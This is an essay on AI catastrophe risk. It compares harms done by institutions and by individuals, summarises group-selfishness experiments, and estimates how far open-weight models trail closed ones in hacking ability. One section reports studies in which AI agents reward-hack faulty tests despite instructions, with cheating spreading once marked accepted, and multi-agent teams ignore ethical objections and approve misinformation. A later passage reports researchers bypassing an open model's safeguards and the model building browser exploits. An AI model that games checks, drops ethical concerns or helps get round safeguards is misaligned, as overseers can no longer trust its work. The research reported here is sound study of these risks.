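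How much incentives matter depends on how hard it is to build a safe superintelligence. If a patient company could do it by spending an extra year and a few billion dollars, then incentives largely determine whether a takeover happens, and penalties for racing would address most of the danger. If nobody knows how to do it, even with unlimited time and money, an unselfish company that believed it had succeeded would be just as dangerous as a selfish one.

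Christiano's view is closer to the second possibility. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If he is right, the payoff of 3 for two careful developers is far too high, because they might still cause a disaster. A penalty for racing would not be enough, and both developers would have to stop before they reached superintelligence, at least until someone found a better method.

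Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and says "they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. So even someone who thinks AI itself is the greatest danger has to change what companies and governments do, because they own the computers it runs on.

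## Do groups behave worse than their members, and humanity better?

In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made the classic case that groups are more selfish than their members. He argued that a person can sometimes weigh a neighbour's interests as fairly as their own, but a nation or a social class hardly ever can, because it is worse at criticising itself and most of its members never meet the people it harms.

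Niebuhr also thought that personal virtue could make a group more dangerous. A soldier who volunteers to die for his country is unselfish, but his country can use that unselfishness to conquer its neighbour. Niebuhr concluded that moral appeals would never be enough to restrain a powerful group, and that other groups would have to push back. In a later passage, quoted in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015), he calls the group more ruthless than the individual and "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered".

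He argued from history, where it is hard to separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of having an army. In a laboratory, psychologists can keep the stakes the same and change only whether people act alone or as a group.

### Games between groups

Most of these experiments use a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as the one between two AI developers. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used a version in which one side's payoffs were as follows, and the other side faced the same choices:

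| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| Side cooperates | 60 | 20 |
| Side competes | 80 | 40 |

As in the developers' game, a side always does better by competing, so a purely selfish player would always compete, whether alone or in a group. The game therefore measures how much restraint people show, and whether they show less when acting for a group.

Wildschut and Insko told some of their 398 students that they were facing another student. They told the rest that they belonged to a group of about ten, facing another group, and that the majority's choice would count. The students in groups competed more, even though everyone chose alone, without discussing the choice with their own side.

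Students who had more power than their opponents, through more control over either the other side's payoff or their own, competed more than students with equal or less power. This was true of individuals as well as groups. Wildschut and Insko also describe an older experiment in which three groups folded paper figures to earn money, and one of them could confiscate what the others had made. That group earned the most, and the experimenters remarked on its callousness.

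*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003), a meta-analysis that pooled 130 comparisons, found that groups generally competed more than individuals. Psychologists call this gap the *discontinuity effect*. It was larger when group members had to make one joint decision than when they chose separately, and when the two sides' interests conflicted severely. It was also larger when the players could talk freely, perhaps because conversation builds trust between two people more easily than between two groups.

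The gap was also larger when the opponent always cooperated than when the opponent repaid cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition. Groups seem more willing than individuals to exploit someone who never retaliates, but they respond to someone who does. This fits Niebuhr's view that restraint has to come from outside the group.

### Why groups compete more

One explanation is fear. People tend to trust a group less than they trust a person, and a player who expects the other side to compete should compete too, because that brings 40 instead of 20. Another explanation is greed, since competing against a trusting opponent brings 80 instead of 60.

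Wildschut and Insko describe several ways a group could make people greedier. Members can encourage one another in a choice that each would find embarrassing alone. They can also avoid blame, because outsiders can't tell who was responsible. They may feel that loyalty obliges them to favour their own side. They can also tell themselves that they are taking the money for their friends' sake. A manager who would never pick a customer's pocket may approve a hidden fee to save jobs in the department.

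Wildschut, van Horen and Hart tested loyalty with 236 female students. Each sat in a cubicle and spoke by video for a minute to someone on the other side of the room before choosing whether to compete. Some played for themselves, and others for a group of three that would share its winnings. Some expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the people on their own side, while others expected to leave separately and keep it secret. The table shows how often they competed.

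| | Playing for themselves | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the choice | 14% | 50% |
| Expected to keep it secret | 17% | 26% |

When choices were secret, the difference between groups and individuals was small enough to be due to chance. It became large only when group members were accountable to their own side. About half of the group members believed that their side wanted them to compete, whether or not the choice was secret, but they were much more likely to act on that belief if their side would find out.

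Reformers often recommend accountability as a remedy for selfish institutions, but this result suggests that it matters a great deal whom people answer to. A chief executive who answers only to shareholders, or a general who answers only to a president, is in much the same position as the students who competed most. Courts and newspapers, by contrast, make leaders answer to people outside the group.

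### Teams with money to divide

In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed economists' research on groups in a wider range of games and concluded that groups follow the predictions of standard game theory more closely than individuals do. Those predictions usually assume that players care only about their own payoff.

Some of what looks like greed in these games may be clearer thinking. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Groups offer less than individuals, but they also accept less, which is sensible because a small share is better than nothing. But groups don't always think more clearly. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2007) note in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered* that teams overbid in auctions more often than individuals.

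The *dictator game* is a purer test of selfishness because one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result, so the first player has no need for strategy or fear of retaliation. Cason and Mui (1997), in *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game*, had people divide money once alone and once in a team of two, with $5 at stake for each person. Individuals gave away 26.1% on average and teams gave 27.6%. The difference is tiny, but in the opposite direction from Niebuhr's prediction. The more generous member tended to determine the team's choice, and Cason and Mui suggest that people want to look good in front of a teammate.

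When Luhan and colleagues repeated the test with teams of three, the teams were more selfish. The 90 students who held the money gave away 19% when they decided alone, then 11% in teams, then 13% alone again. Twenty other students made all three decisions alone and gave roughly the same each time, so repetition doesn't explain the drop.

Being in a selfish team apparently made students less generous. Those whose team gave less than they had first given alone almost always cut their own gift afterwards. Those whose team was at least as generous as they had been showed no consistent change. If the same happens at work, a selfish organisation could make its members more selfish, while a generous one might not make them more generous.

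Luhan and colleagues also report that the most selfish member had the most influence on the team. That finding is fragile, since the members' earlier gifts explained only 8% of the variation among the 30 teams. The teams communicated through an anonymous chat program, so no one could earn a reputation for kindness. If Cason and Mui are right about why people become more generous in company, the anonymity may partly explain the opposite results. Whether a group behaves better or worse than its members would then depend on whether they want to seem kind or shrewd to one another.

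### From students to companies and states

A team of students that exists for an hour is very different from an oil company. The students are strangers playing for a few pounds, usually once, and they have no lawyers, brand or boss. Psychologists have also found the discontinuity effect in diaries of everyday life and among Dutch and Japanese participants, so it isn't limited to British and American laboratories. But the diaries don't show how company boards behave.

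Some differences between real organisations and student groups should make the organisations behave worse. Companies build loyalty over years, tie pay to profit and can dismiss people who object. They also make decisions jointly and under severe conflicts of interest, and both conditions widened the gap between groups and individuals in the meta-analysis by Wildschut and colleagues. Other differences should make organisations behave better. Companies and states deal repeatedly with the same partners, who can retaliate later, much like the reciprocating opponents who narrowed the gap. Organisations can also adopt procedures that a student team lacks, such as an ethics committee or an independent audit.

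A deeper weakness of the prisoner's dilemma as a model of institutional harm is that its groups hurt rival groups, whereas an organisation that creates an externality hurts outsiders. Competition between organisations can even be good for outsiders. If two petrol stations on the same road "cooperate" by keeping their prices high, drivers pay more. A group that competes hard with its rivals may therefore be selfish without being dangerous to the public.

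A company that pollutes a river is closer to the dictator game, because the people downstream have to accept whatever it does. The evidence on that game is divided. Niebuhr's claim is therefore well supported for conflicts between groups, but less so for how groups treat people who have no power over them.

### Groups of AI agents

Companies now give work to teams of AI agents, which have no jobs or savings to protect. Researchers can use these teams to study whether a group can bring out bad behaviour even when its members have nothing personal to gain.

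Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to use any trick to get past the test, and to report the fault if they couldn't finish honestly. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

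Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked well only if they came early. After the same warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did when it was already recorded as accepted.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

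Official approval seems to have acted as permission, because the same cheat spread much more when the record listed it as accepted. But seeing a teammate's cheat also taught the other agents how to pass a test that every honest program failed. This is like an office worker learning from a colleague both that the company never checks expense claims and how to forge a receipt.

The 94% figure should be read with caution because about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the live teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. The same sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated,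 and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

Cheating has spread in less controlled settings too. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems, and 14% of them cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. In one run, the agents solved 37 problems honestly before one of them found a flaw in the grader, and fake proofs then cleared the other 34 in 27 minutes. The technology site tbreak adds that about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

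In such cases it is hard to tell whether agents corrupt one another or agents already inclined to cheat find one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about agents that used a shared message board, since they probably would not have found it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. This is much less of a concern in Vaid's experiments, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

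Shen and colleagues compared simulated consultancies and software companies with single agents, and their results show how a group can suppress its members' ethical judgment. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored them, stopped writing to them and finished the proposal without them. In the software company, a reviewing agent approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced program itself. Human raters who didn't know where each proposal came from also judged the consultancy's proposals less ethical than those of single agents, scoring them 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

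Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of the consultancy, with different sizes, hierarchies and roles, and the ethical gap between groups and single agents did not depend strongly on any of them. The choice of model mattered more. With a newer Claude model, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and almost vanished in a hospital task, but it stayed the same size in a news recommendation task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, in one case because single agents already scored badly.

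None of these agents stood to profit from what it did, so *collective selfishness* in the human sense doesn't quite describe their behavior. The trouble came from official approval, narrow jobs and colleagues who stopped listening, all of which are common in human offices. Some of the harm people blame on corporate greed may have the same causes, in which case replacing greedy managers would not remove it.

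### Would humanity decide better?

Even if groups are often worse than their members, humanity as a whole may be better, because it has no rival group to fear and no outsiders to unite against. It also suffers nearly all the harm its own actions cause.

Suppose a thousand farmers live around a lake. Each can save $100 a year by dumping waste in it, which does $1 of damage to every farmer, including the one who dumps. Dumping leaves a farmer $99 better off whatever the others do, so a selfish farmer will dump. If they all dump, each saves $100 but suffers $1,000 of damage. If they could vote on a ban that binds everyone, even the most selfish farmer should vote for it, because it would leave each of them $900 better off.

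The farmers are no kinder when they vote than when they dump. "Humanity behaves better" could describe how people behave on average or what they would choose if they all decided together, and these can be opposites. Even if a vote of all humanity would forbid a reckless weapon, it doesn't follow that humanity as it is will avoid building one.

A joint decision also limits the influence of rare, extreme wishes. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who want mass death, would lose a vote of all humanity by billions, although one of them with the right tools could cause a catastrophe alone. But a vote can't correct a prejudice that most people share, and most societies accepted slavery for much of recorded history.

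A majority can also treat everyone else as outsiders. A plan that gave 51% of people $10 each and took $100 from each of the others would win a vote, although it would do far more harm than good. A world that decided everything by majority would need protections for minorities, just as a country does.

Publicity helps a little, because it is awkward to defend a selfish plan in front of the people it will harm. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with no votes against and eight abstentions. But several governments that voted for it still ruled colonies, so speaking to the whole world had improved what they said faster than what they did.

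Humanity's treatment of animals is the best evidence of how it treats outsiders, and the record is poor. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many spend their lives in crowded sheds. Most people buy the meat, so companies and governments aren't solely to blame. The record counts against people's average conduct as well as their collective decisions.

Suppose the farmers' waste harmed only a town downstream, which had no vote. Selfish farmers would then unanimously reject the ban. Future generations are outsiders like the town, since they can't vote, sue or boycott anyone. People's love for their children and grandchildren gives future generations some protection, but part of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will still be in the air in thousands of years, long after those grandchildren have died.

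Humanity has no reliable way to make joint decisions, even when nearly everybody would gain from them. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and most of its resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. Treaties bind only the governments that join them. Humanity therefore has to make its decisions through states, which are the organisations whose selfishness is in question.

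Climate change shows how much this matters. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for a paper published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024. They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but that people thought, on average, that only 43% of their compatriots would do the same. Saying yes to a survey costs nothing, so the 69% is probably too high. Still, the goodwill appears to be widespread, and people underestimate it. Governments promised in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

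Governments did much better with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually joined it, and countries have since phased out nearly all of those chemicals. People were no more virtuous in this case, but the problem was easier to solve because only a few companies made the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so even a government that cared nothing for the ozone layer had a reason to join.

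## Who has caused the largest harms so far?

Experiments with students and AI agents can show how groups behave when little is at stake. To see what governments, companies and private people do with real power, one has to count deaths, and the counts are rough. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher warn in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) that data tend to get worse as emergencies become more severe.

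### Governments

The best-known count of killings by governments comes from *20th Century Democide*, by the political scientist R. J. Rummel. He defined *democide* as a government's deliberate killing of unarmed people. He also counted deaths in labour camps, and in famines that a government caused on purpose or through reckless indifference. He collected more than 8,100 estimates and concluded that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, over four times the 38.5 million who died in battle, though he acknowledged that the true figure could be near 360 million.

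Rummel later raised his total for the century to 262 million. According to a note on the web page *20th Century Democide*, he added 38 million for the famine under Mao Zedong, which he had left out, and 50 million for deaths in colonies. About a third of the new total therefore comes from two decisions about what to include.

Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, admired Rummel's effort but complained that he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She also noted that he inferred intent from results, so he was likely to count deaths as murder if a policy led inevitably to them. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia and found them much too high, because they came largely from hearsay and biased authors. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. That assumption fails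 when estimates vary widely, because guesses can't go below zero but have no upper limit. If a regime really killed 100,000 people and the guesses run from 20,000 to a million, the midpoint is 510,000.

The Jewish Chronicle's review of Daniel Goldhagen's book on mass slaughter gives a conservative figure of 83 million people murdered since 1900, or between 127 and 175 million if victims of deliberate famine are included.

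Leitenberg (2006), in *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century*, estimates that wars killed 136.5 to 148.5 million people. This is far more than Rummel's 38.5 million because Leitenberg includes civilians and people who died of hunger or disease caused by the fighting. He attributes about 89 million more deaths to political decisions outside war, mostly in the Soviet Union and China. Adding his total to Rummel's would count some deaths twice. For example, Leitenberg counts the victims of Nazi concentration camps among the war dead, while Rummel counts them as murdered.

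In a 2018 interview with Tufts Now, de Waal called famine "a very specific political product". The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that great famines, those that killed at least 100,000 people, killed about 140 million people in total between 1870 and 2022. Most of these famines had some connection with war, and de Waal and colleagues find that drought rarely caused one unless war or government policy contributed.

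The deadliest famine followed China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. The Communist Party forced farmers into communes and sent many of them to make steel or build dams. Local officials, who risked punishment if they admitted failure, exaggerated their harvests. The state took its share based on the reported figures, which left too little grain to live on in many villages. De Waal and colleagues put the deaths at 36 million, about a quarter of all famine deaths since 1870. Leitenberg cites lower figures, including "at least 16 million" from the Chinese press.

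### Terrorists and murderers

In recent years, homicide has killed more people than war. Between 2019 and 2021, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, homicide killed an average of 440,000 people a year, armed conflict 94,000 and terrorism 22,000. Individuals acting alone did not cause all of the homicide and terrorism deaths, since gangs commit many murders and organised groups carry out much of the world's terrorism.

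Nobody counted murders worldwide for most of the twentieth century, so any total is a rough estimate. Professional Security gives the homicide rate in 2000 as 6.9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, with an average world population of about 3 billion, murderers would have killed around 21 million people over the century. The true rate may have been higher, but it would have to be four times as high to match even the conservative count of mass murder.

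### Companies whose products kill

The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) puts tobacco deaths at more than 7 million a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. At that rate, tobacco kills as many people in about 24 years as governments murdered in 88 years by Rummel's first count. WHO's *Tobacco* (2023) gave a higher total of more than 8 million deaths a year, but a lower figure of 1.3 million for non-smokers. Jamaica Gleaner's *Smoking kills 7 million people each year, says WHO* (2017) reported a warning that tobacco deaths this century would reach a billion.

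Cigarette manufacturers had good reason to know early that their product was dangerous. In December 1953, after researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and agreed on a joint publicity campaign. They spent the following decades telling smokers that the science was unsettled. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

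Asbestos is a mineral that builders used for insulation and fireproofing. Its fibres lodge in the lungs and can cause cancer decades later. The WHO attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos at work. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American manufacturer, wrote to a lawyer at another asbestos company that the less people said about asbestos, the better off they would both be. Companies kept selling it for decades, and most workers who handled it did not know how it could harm them.

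### Companies and kings that ruled

Unlike a tobacco company, which has to persuade people to buy its cigarettes, the English East India Company eventually gained the power to tax people. It began in 1600 as a trading venture. Its private army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there.

The rains failed in 1769, and by the following year huge numbers of people were starving. The Company offered little relief and kept collecting the land tax. Warren Hastings, its governor in Bengal, reported in 1772 that revenue in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine. Meanwhile, the Company's directors in London had raised the dividend. Hastings guessed that a third of the population had died, which later writers turned into 10 million people. The historian Rajat Datta thinks the number was a little over a million.

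In a normal market, customers who feel cheated can go elsewhere or may get help from a court or a minister. Bengal's farmers had neither option, because the company that took their money was also the government. The problem continued after the British Crown replaced the company in 1858. Crown officials also answered mainly to people in London, and a famine in 1876–78 killed at least five million people in India.

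Leopold II's rule over the Congo combined the powers of a state, a business and a private individual. In 1885 the European powers recognised Leopold, the king of Belgium, as sovereign of the Congo Free State, which he held personally and the Belgian government did not run. He had his own army there and granted vast areas to rubber companies in which his state held shares. Soldiers and company guards took hostages to make villagers gather wild rubber, and flogged, mutilated or shot people who brought too little.

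Leitenberg, following the writer Adam Hochschild, estimates that 10 million people had died in King Leopold's Congo by 1908, when Belgium took the colony from him. Nobody had taken a census, and some historians think the number was much lower. It is also unclear whether to attribute these deaths to Leopold as an individual or to the state he ruled. Many people are greedy, but a private citizen with Leopold's greed could not have forced a country's people to work for him.

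Leopold was far more dangerous in the office without checks. As king of Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, and he committed no crimes against Belgians comparable to those in the Congo, where no one could overrule him. Racism and distance also mattered, since Belgian voters would hardly have ignored severed hands in Antwerp.

### How the ranking changes

| Actor and harm | Period | Deaths | Source | How uncertain |
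|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments: killing unarmed people | 1900–87 | 170 million | Rummel | Possibly near 360 million; critics think it too high |
| Governments and rebels: war | 1900–2000 | 136.5–148.5 million | Leitenberg | Far lower if only battle deaths count |
| Chinese government: Great Leap famine | 1958–62 | 36 million | de Waal and colleagues | Lower estimates start at 16 million |
| East India Company: Bengal famine | 1769–70 | 1–10 million | Datta; Hastings | No reliable count of the population |
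| Tobacco companies | Each year now | 7 million | WHO | 8 million in the 2023 estimate |
| Asbestos companies | Each year now | 200,000 | WHO | Covers only exposure at work |
| Murderers, including gangs | Each year, 2019–21 | 440,000 | UNODC | Many countries have poor records |
| Terrorists | Each year, 2019–21 | 22,000 | UNODC | Depends on who counts as a terrorist |

If only intended killing counts, governments are responsible for by far the most deaths and companies for almost none, since cigarette makers, for example, don't want their customers to die. But this test is narrow even for tyrants. Of the 2 million people who died under Pol Pot in Cambodia, Leitenberg estimates that the regime directly killed at most 100,000. The rest died of hunger or illness because of its policies, so counting only intended killing would leave out about 95% of the deaths.

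Companies are also among the largest causes of harm if foreseeable harm counts. In 2008 the WHO estimated that tobacco had killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, not far below the toll of all the century's wars. The same standard has to apply to governments. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government held back the drugs that treat it. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that this led to more than 330,000 deaths. The Chinese state also shares the blame for tobacco deaths, because it owns the world's largest cigarette maker, China National Tobacco Corporation.

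Smoking is less of a free choice than it looks, which weakens the view that smokers' choices clear the manufacturers. Nicotine is highly addictive, many smokers start as teenagers, and over 60% of smokers in the countries the WHO cites said they intended to quit. Even if companies bore no responsibility for smokers' deaths, the 1.6 million non-smokers killed each year by second-hand smoke would still outnumber the yearly victims of homicide, conflict and terrorism combined by almost three to one. If companies bore full responsibility for those deaths and half the responsibility for smokers' deaths, their share would be about 4.3 million deaths a year. A defender of the industry could reply that smokers, not companies, lit the cigarettes that harmed the people around them. Asbestos companies can't make a similar argument, because their victims were mostly doing their jobs.

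The gap between the harm done by institutions and by individuals is even wider per actor than in total. A typical murderer kills one person. Five companies sell roughly four-fifths of the world's cigarettes, which amounts to about a million deaths a year per company. The 219 regimes and groups in Rummel's data killed an average of nearly 800,000 people each, but most killed far fewer, because 15 regimes were responsible for almost nine-tenths of the deaths.

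Rummel thought absolute power set the worst regimes apart, writing that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely". He calculated that democracies had committed only about 1% of democide, but that was before he added 50 million colonial deaths, and several colonial powers held elections at home. Harff objects that power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. Saudi Arabia is highly authoritarian but executes people in the hundreds, whereas democratic Sri Lanka killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while crushing a rebellion in 1989–90. Harff finds that the worst killers were mostly trying to remake society according to an ideology.

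The deaths could also be attributed to a few men instead of to governments. Rummel considered a murderous state a convenient fiction, because people give the orders, and he named Stalin, Mao and Hitler among the nine men most responsible. Valentino, in *Final Solutions*, finds that mass killing usually begins with a small group of leaders and often goes ahead without active support from the wider society, so removing that group might stop the killing. But these leaders still differ from ordinary murderers because they had police forces to carry out their orders.

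### What institutions have prevented

A count of the deaths institutions caused leaves out the deaths they prevented. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker compared violence in societies with and without states. In the prehistoric burial sites he examined, violence accounted for about 15% of deaths on average. His figure for the twentieth century was about 3%, including genocides and man-made famines. If both figures are right, living under a state cut a person's risk of violent death by four-fifths.

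The 15% is the weaker figure. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson replied that Pinker's list favoured unusually violent sites, and that some of them contained only one violent death. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers and found that more than half involved a lone killer, which means that much of this violence was murder rather than war. That weakens the claim that early people fought constantly, but it fits the idea that states mainly protect people from one another. The evidence from Europe is firmer. According to the criminologist Manuel Eisner, England's homicide rate fell from more than 20 per 100,000 in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century, as courts replaced private revenge.

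States have also saved people from disease. Smallpox was still killing around 2 million people a year in 1967, when governments began a joint campaign to eradicate it, and it was gone within about a decade. If deaths had continued at the 1967 rate, smallpox would have killed nearly 100 million more people by now. The Soviet Union, one of the worst killers on Rummel's list, donated more than a billion doses of the vaccine.

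Companies produced much of the wealth that separates modern life from that of a medieval peasant. In 1913 the German company BASF opened a factory that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser from this process now helps grow the food of roughly half the people alive. Soon after the factory opened, Germany was also using BASF's ammonia to make explosives for the First World War.

These benefits matter when deciding whether to weaken governments and companies in general, since on balance most people are probably better off with these institutions. But to judge which actors could cause the next catastrophe, we should look only at the harms, because a government that has vaccinated millions of people can still start a war.

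### What the record can say about AI

A few disasters dominate the totals. The Second World War accounts for about half of Leitenberg's war deaths, and it killed as many people as murderers worldwide would in about 160 years at the current rate. Murder is steadier, with the yearly number mostly staying between 400,000 and 450,000 for two decades, according to UNODC. Individuals therefore look more dangerous than governments in most years but much less dangerous over a century.

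Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts spanning two thousand years. They argue that the average toll of past wars understates the danger, because the sample probably doesn't contain the worst war that could happen. After correcting for this, they estimated the expected toll of a large war at about twice the observed average. Many of the older figures are little better than guesses, but the pattern held when they left out part of the data.

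They also found that wars with at least 5 million casualties came about 93 years apart on average, at irregular intervals. If such wars occur at random, the chance of going 60 years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52%. If the world had become twice as safe, with an average of 186 years between such wars, the chance would be 72%. Sixty years without one would be only 1.4 times as likely in the safer world, so it is very weak evidence of progress. For the same reason, Grace's argument can't rule out a small yearly risk.

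The record of individuals has a different flaw, because the death tolls reflect the weapons people had as well as what they wanted. In 2003 a man used petrol to set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died, which makes him one of the deadliest lone attackers in history. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and laboratories, killed far fewer people than a minor war. For the expected-harm formula, history gives some idea of how many people try to kill strangers, but hardly any idea of how much harm they could do with a tool no one has had yet.

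The past record of governments could also understate the harm they might do with AI, because a ruler with obedient AI would need far fewer of the guards, clerks and informers who worked for Stalin and Mao. So the fact that institutions have killed many more people than individuals have doesn't settle which of the two dangers AI will increase faster. It is also no guide to the danger from AI systems that act for themselves, because they have no comparable history.

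Motives are likely to change more slowly than technology. Tobacco and asbestos companies learned early that their products were deadly, but because the deaths came decades after the sales, they could profit for a long time by keeping quiet. An AI company that discovered a slow or hidden harm in its product would face a similar temptation.

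## Does AI spread dangerous capability or concentrate it?

Past death tolls depended on the weapons people had, so the danger from AI depends on who gets its most dangerous abilities and how soon. If a model that can break into a company's network becomes free to download within months, people who fear individuals have a stronger case. People who fear institutions have a stronger case if a few companies and governments stay far ahead of everyone else, because exclusive access to the best AI is one route to a coup.

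Freely available models could become dangerous even while the leaders' advantage grows. A lone attacker's power depends on how good the best free model is compared with the target's defences, whereas a would-be ruler's power depends on how much better his model is than anything his opponents have.

### How far behind are the open models?

Raschka's estimate of three months comes from an index that puts models of different ages on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. The first public closed model to score at least that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights became public on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so an estimate made just after a release makes open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

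The research group Epoch AI measured hacking ability in a similar way. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 160 on an index of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had reached 162 in April, so the best open model was six to seven months behind in October. By then the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

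Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, where one attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model from November 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February.

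The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may overstate open models' abilities.

### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, tried to make its open model less useful to attackers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore eliminated only about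 a sixth of the improvement over K3, presumably because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill.

Anyone who wanted more capability could download a rival model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test, or train Kimi further on the missing material. Even without that material, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi did about as well as a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

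Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They published the result through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found much the same with the previous version. That model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

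Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that one such model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 each and without human help. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and users stay exposed until the update reaches them. Anyone who visited the web page the model built could have had files stolen from their computer. The researchers could not do the same to Chrome.

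### Who can afford to run them?

Downloading a model is free, but running it isn't. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, about a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. A lone attacker would have to rent servers, pay someone else to run the model, or wait for a smaller one. The wait may be short, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

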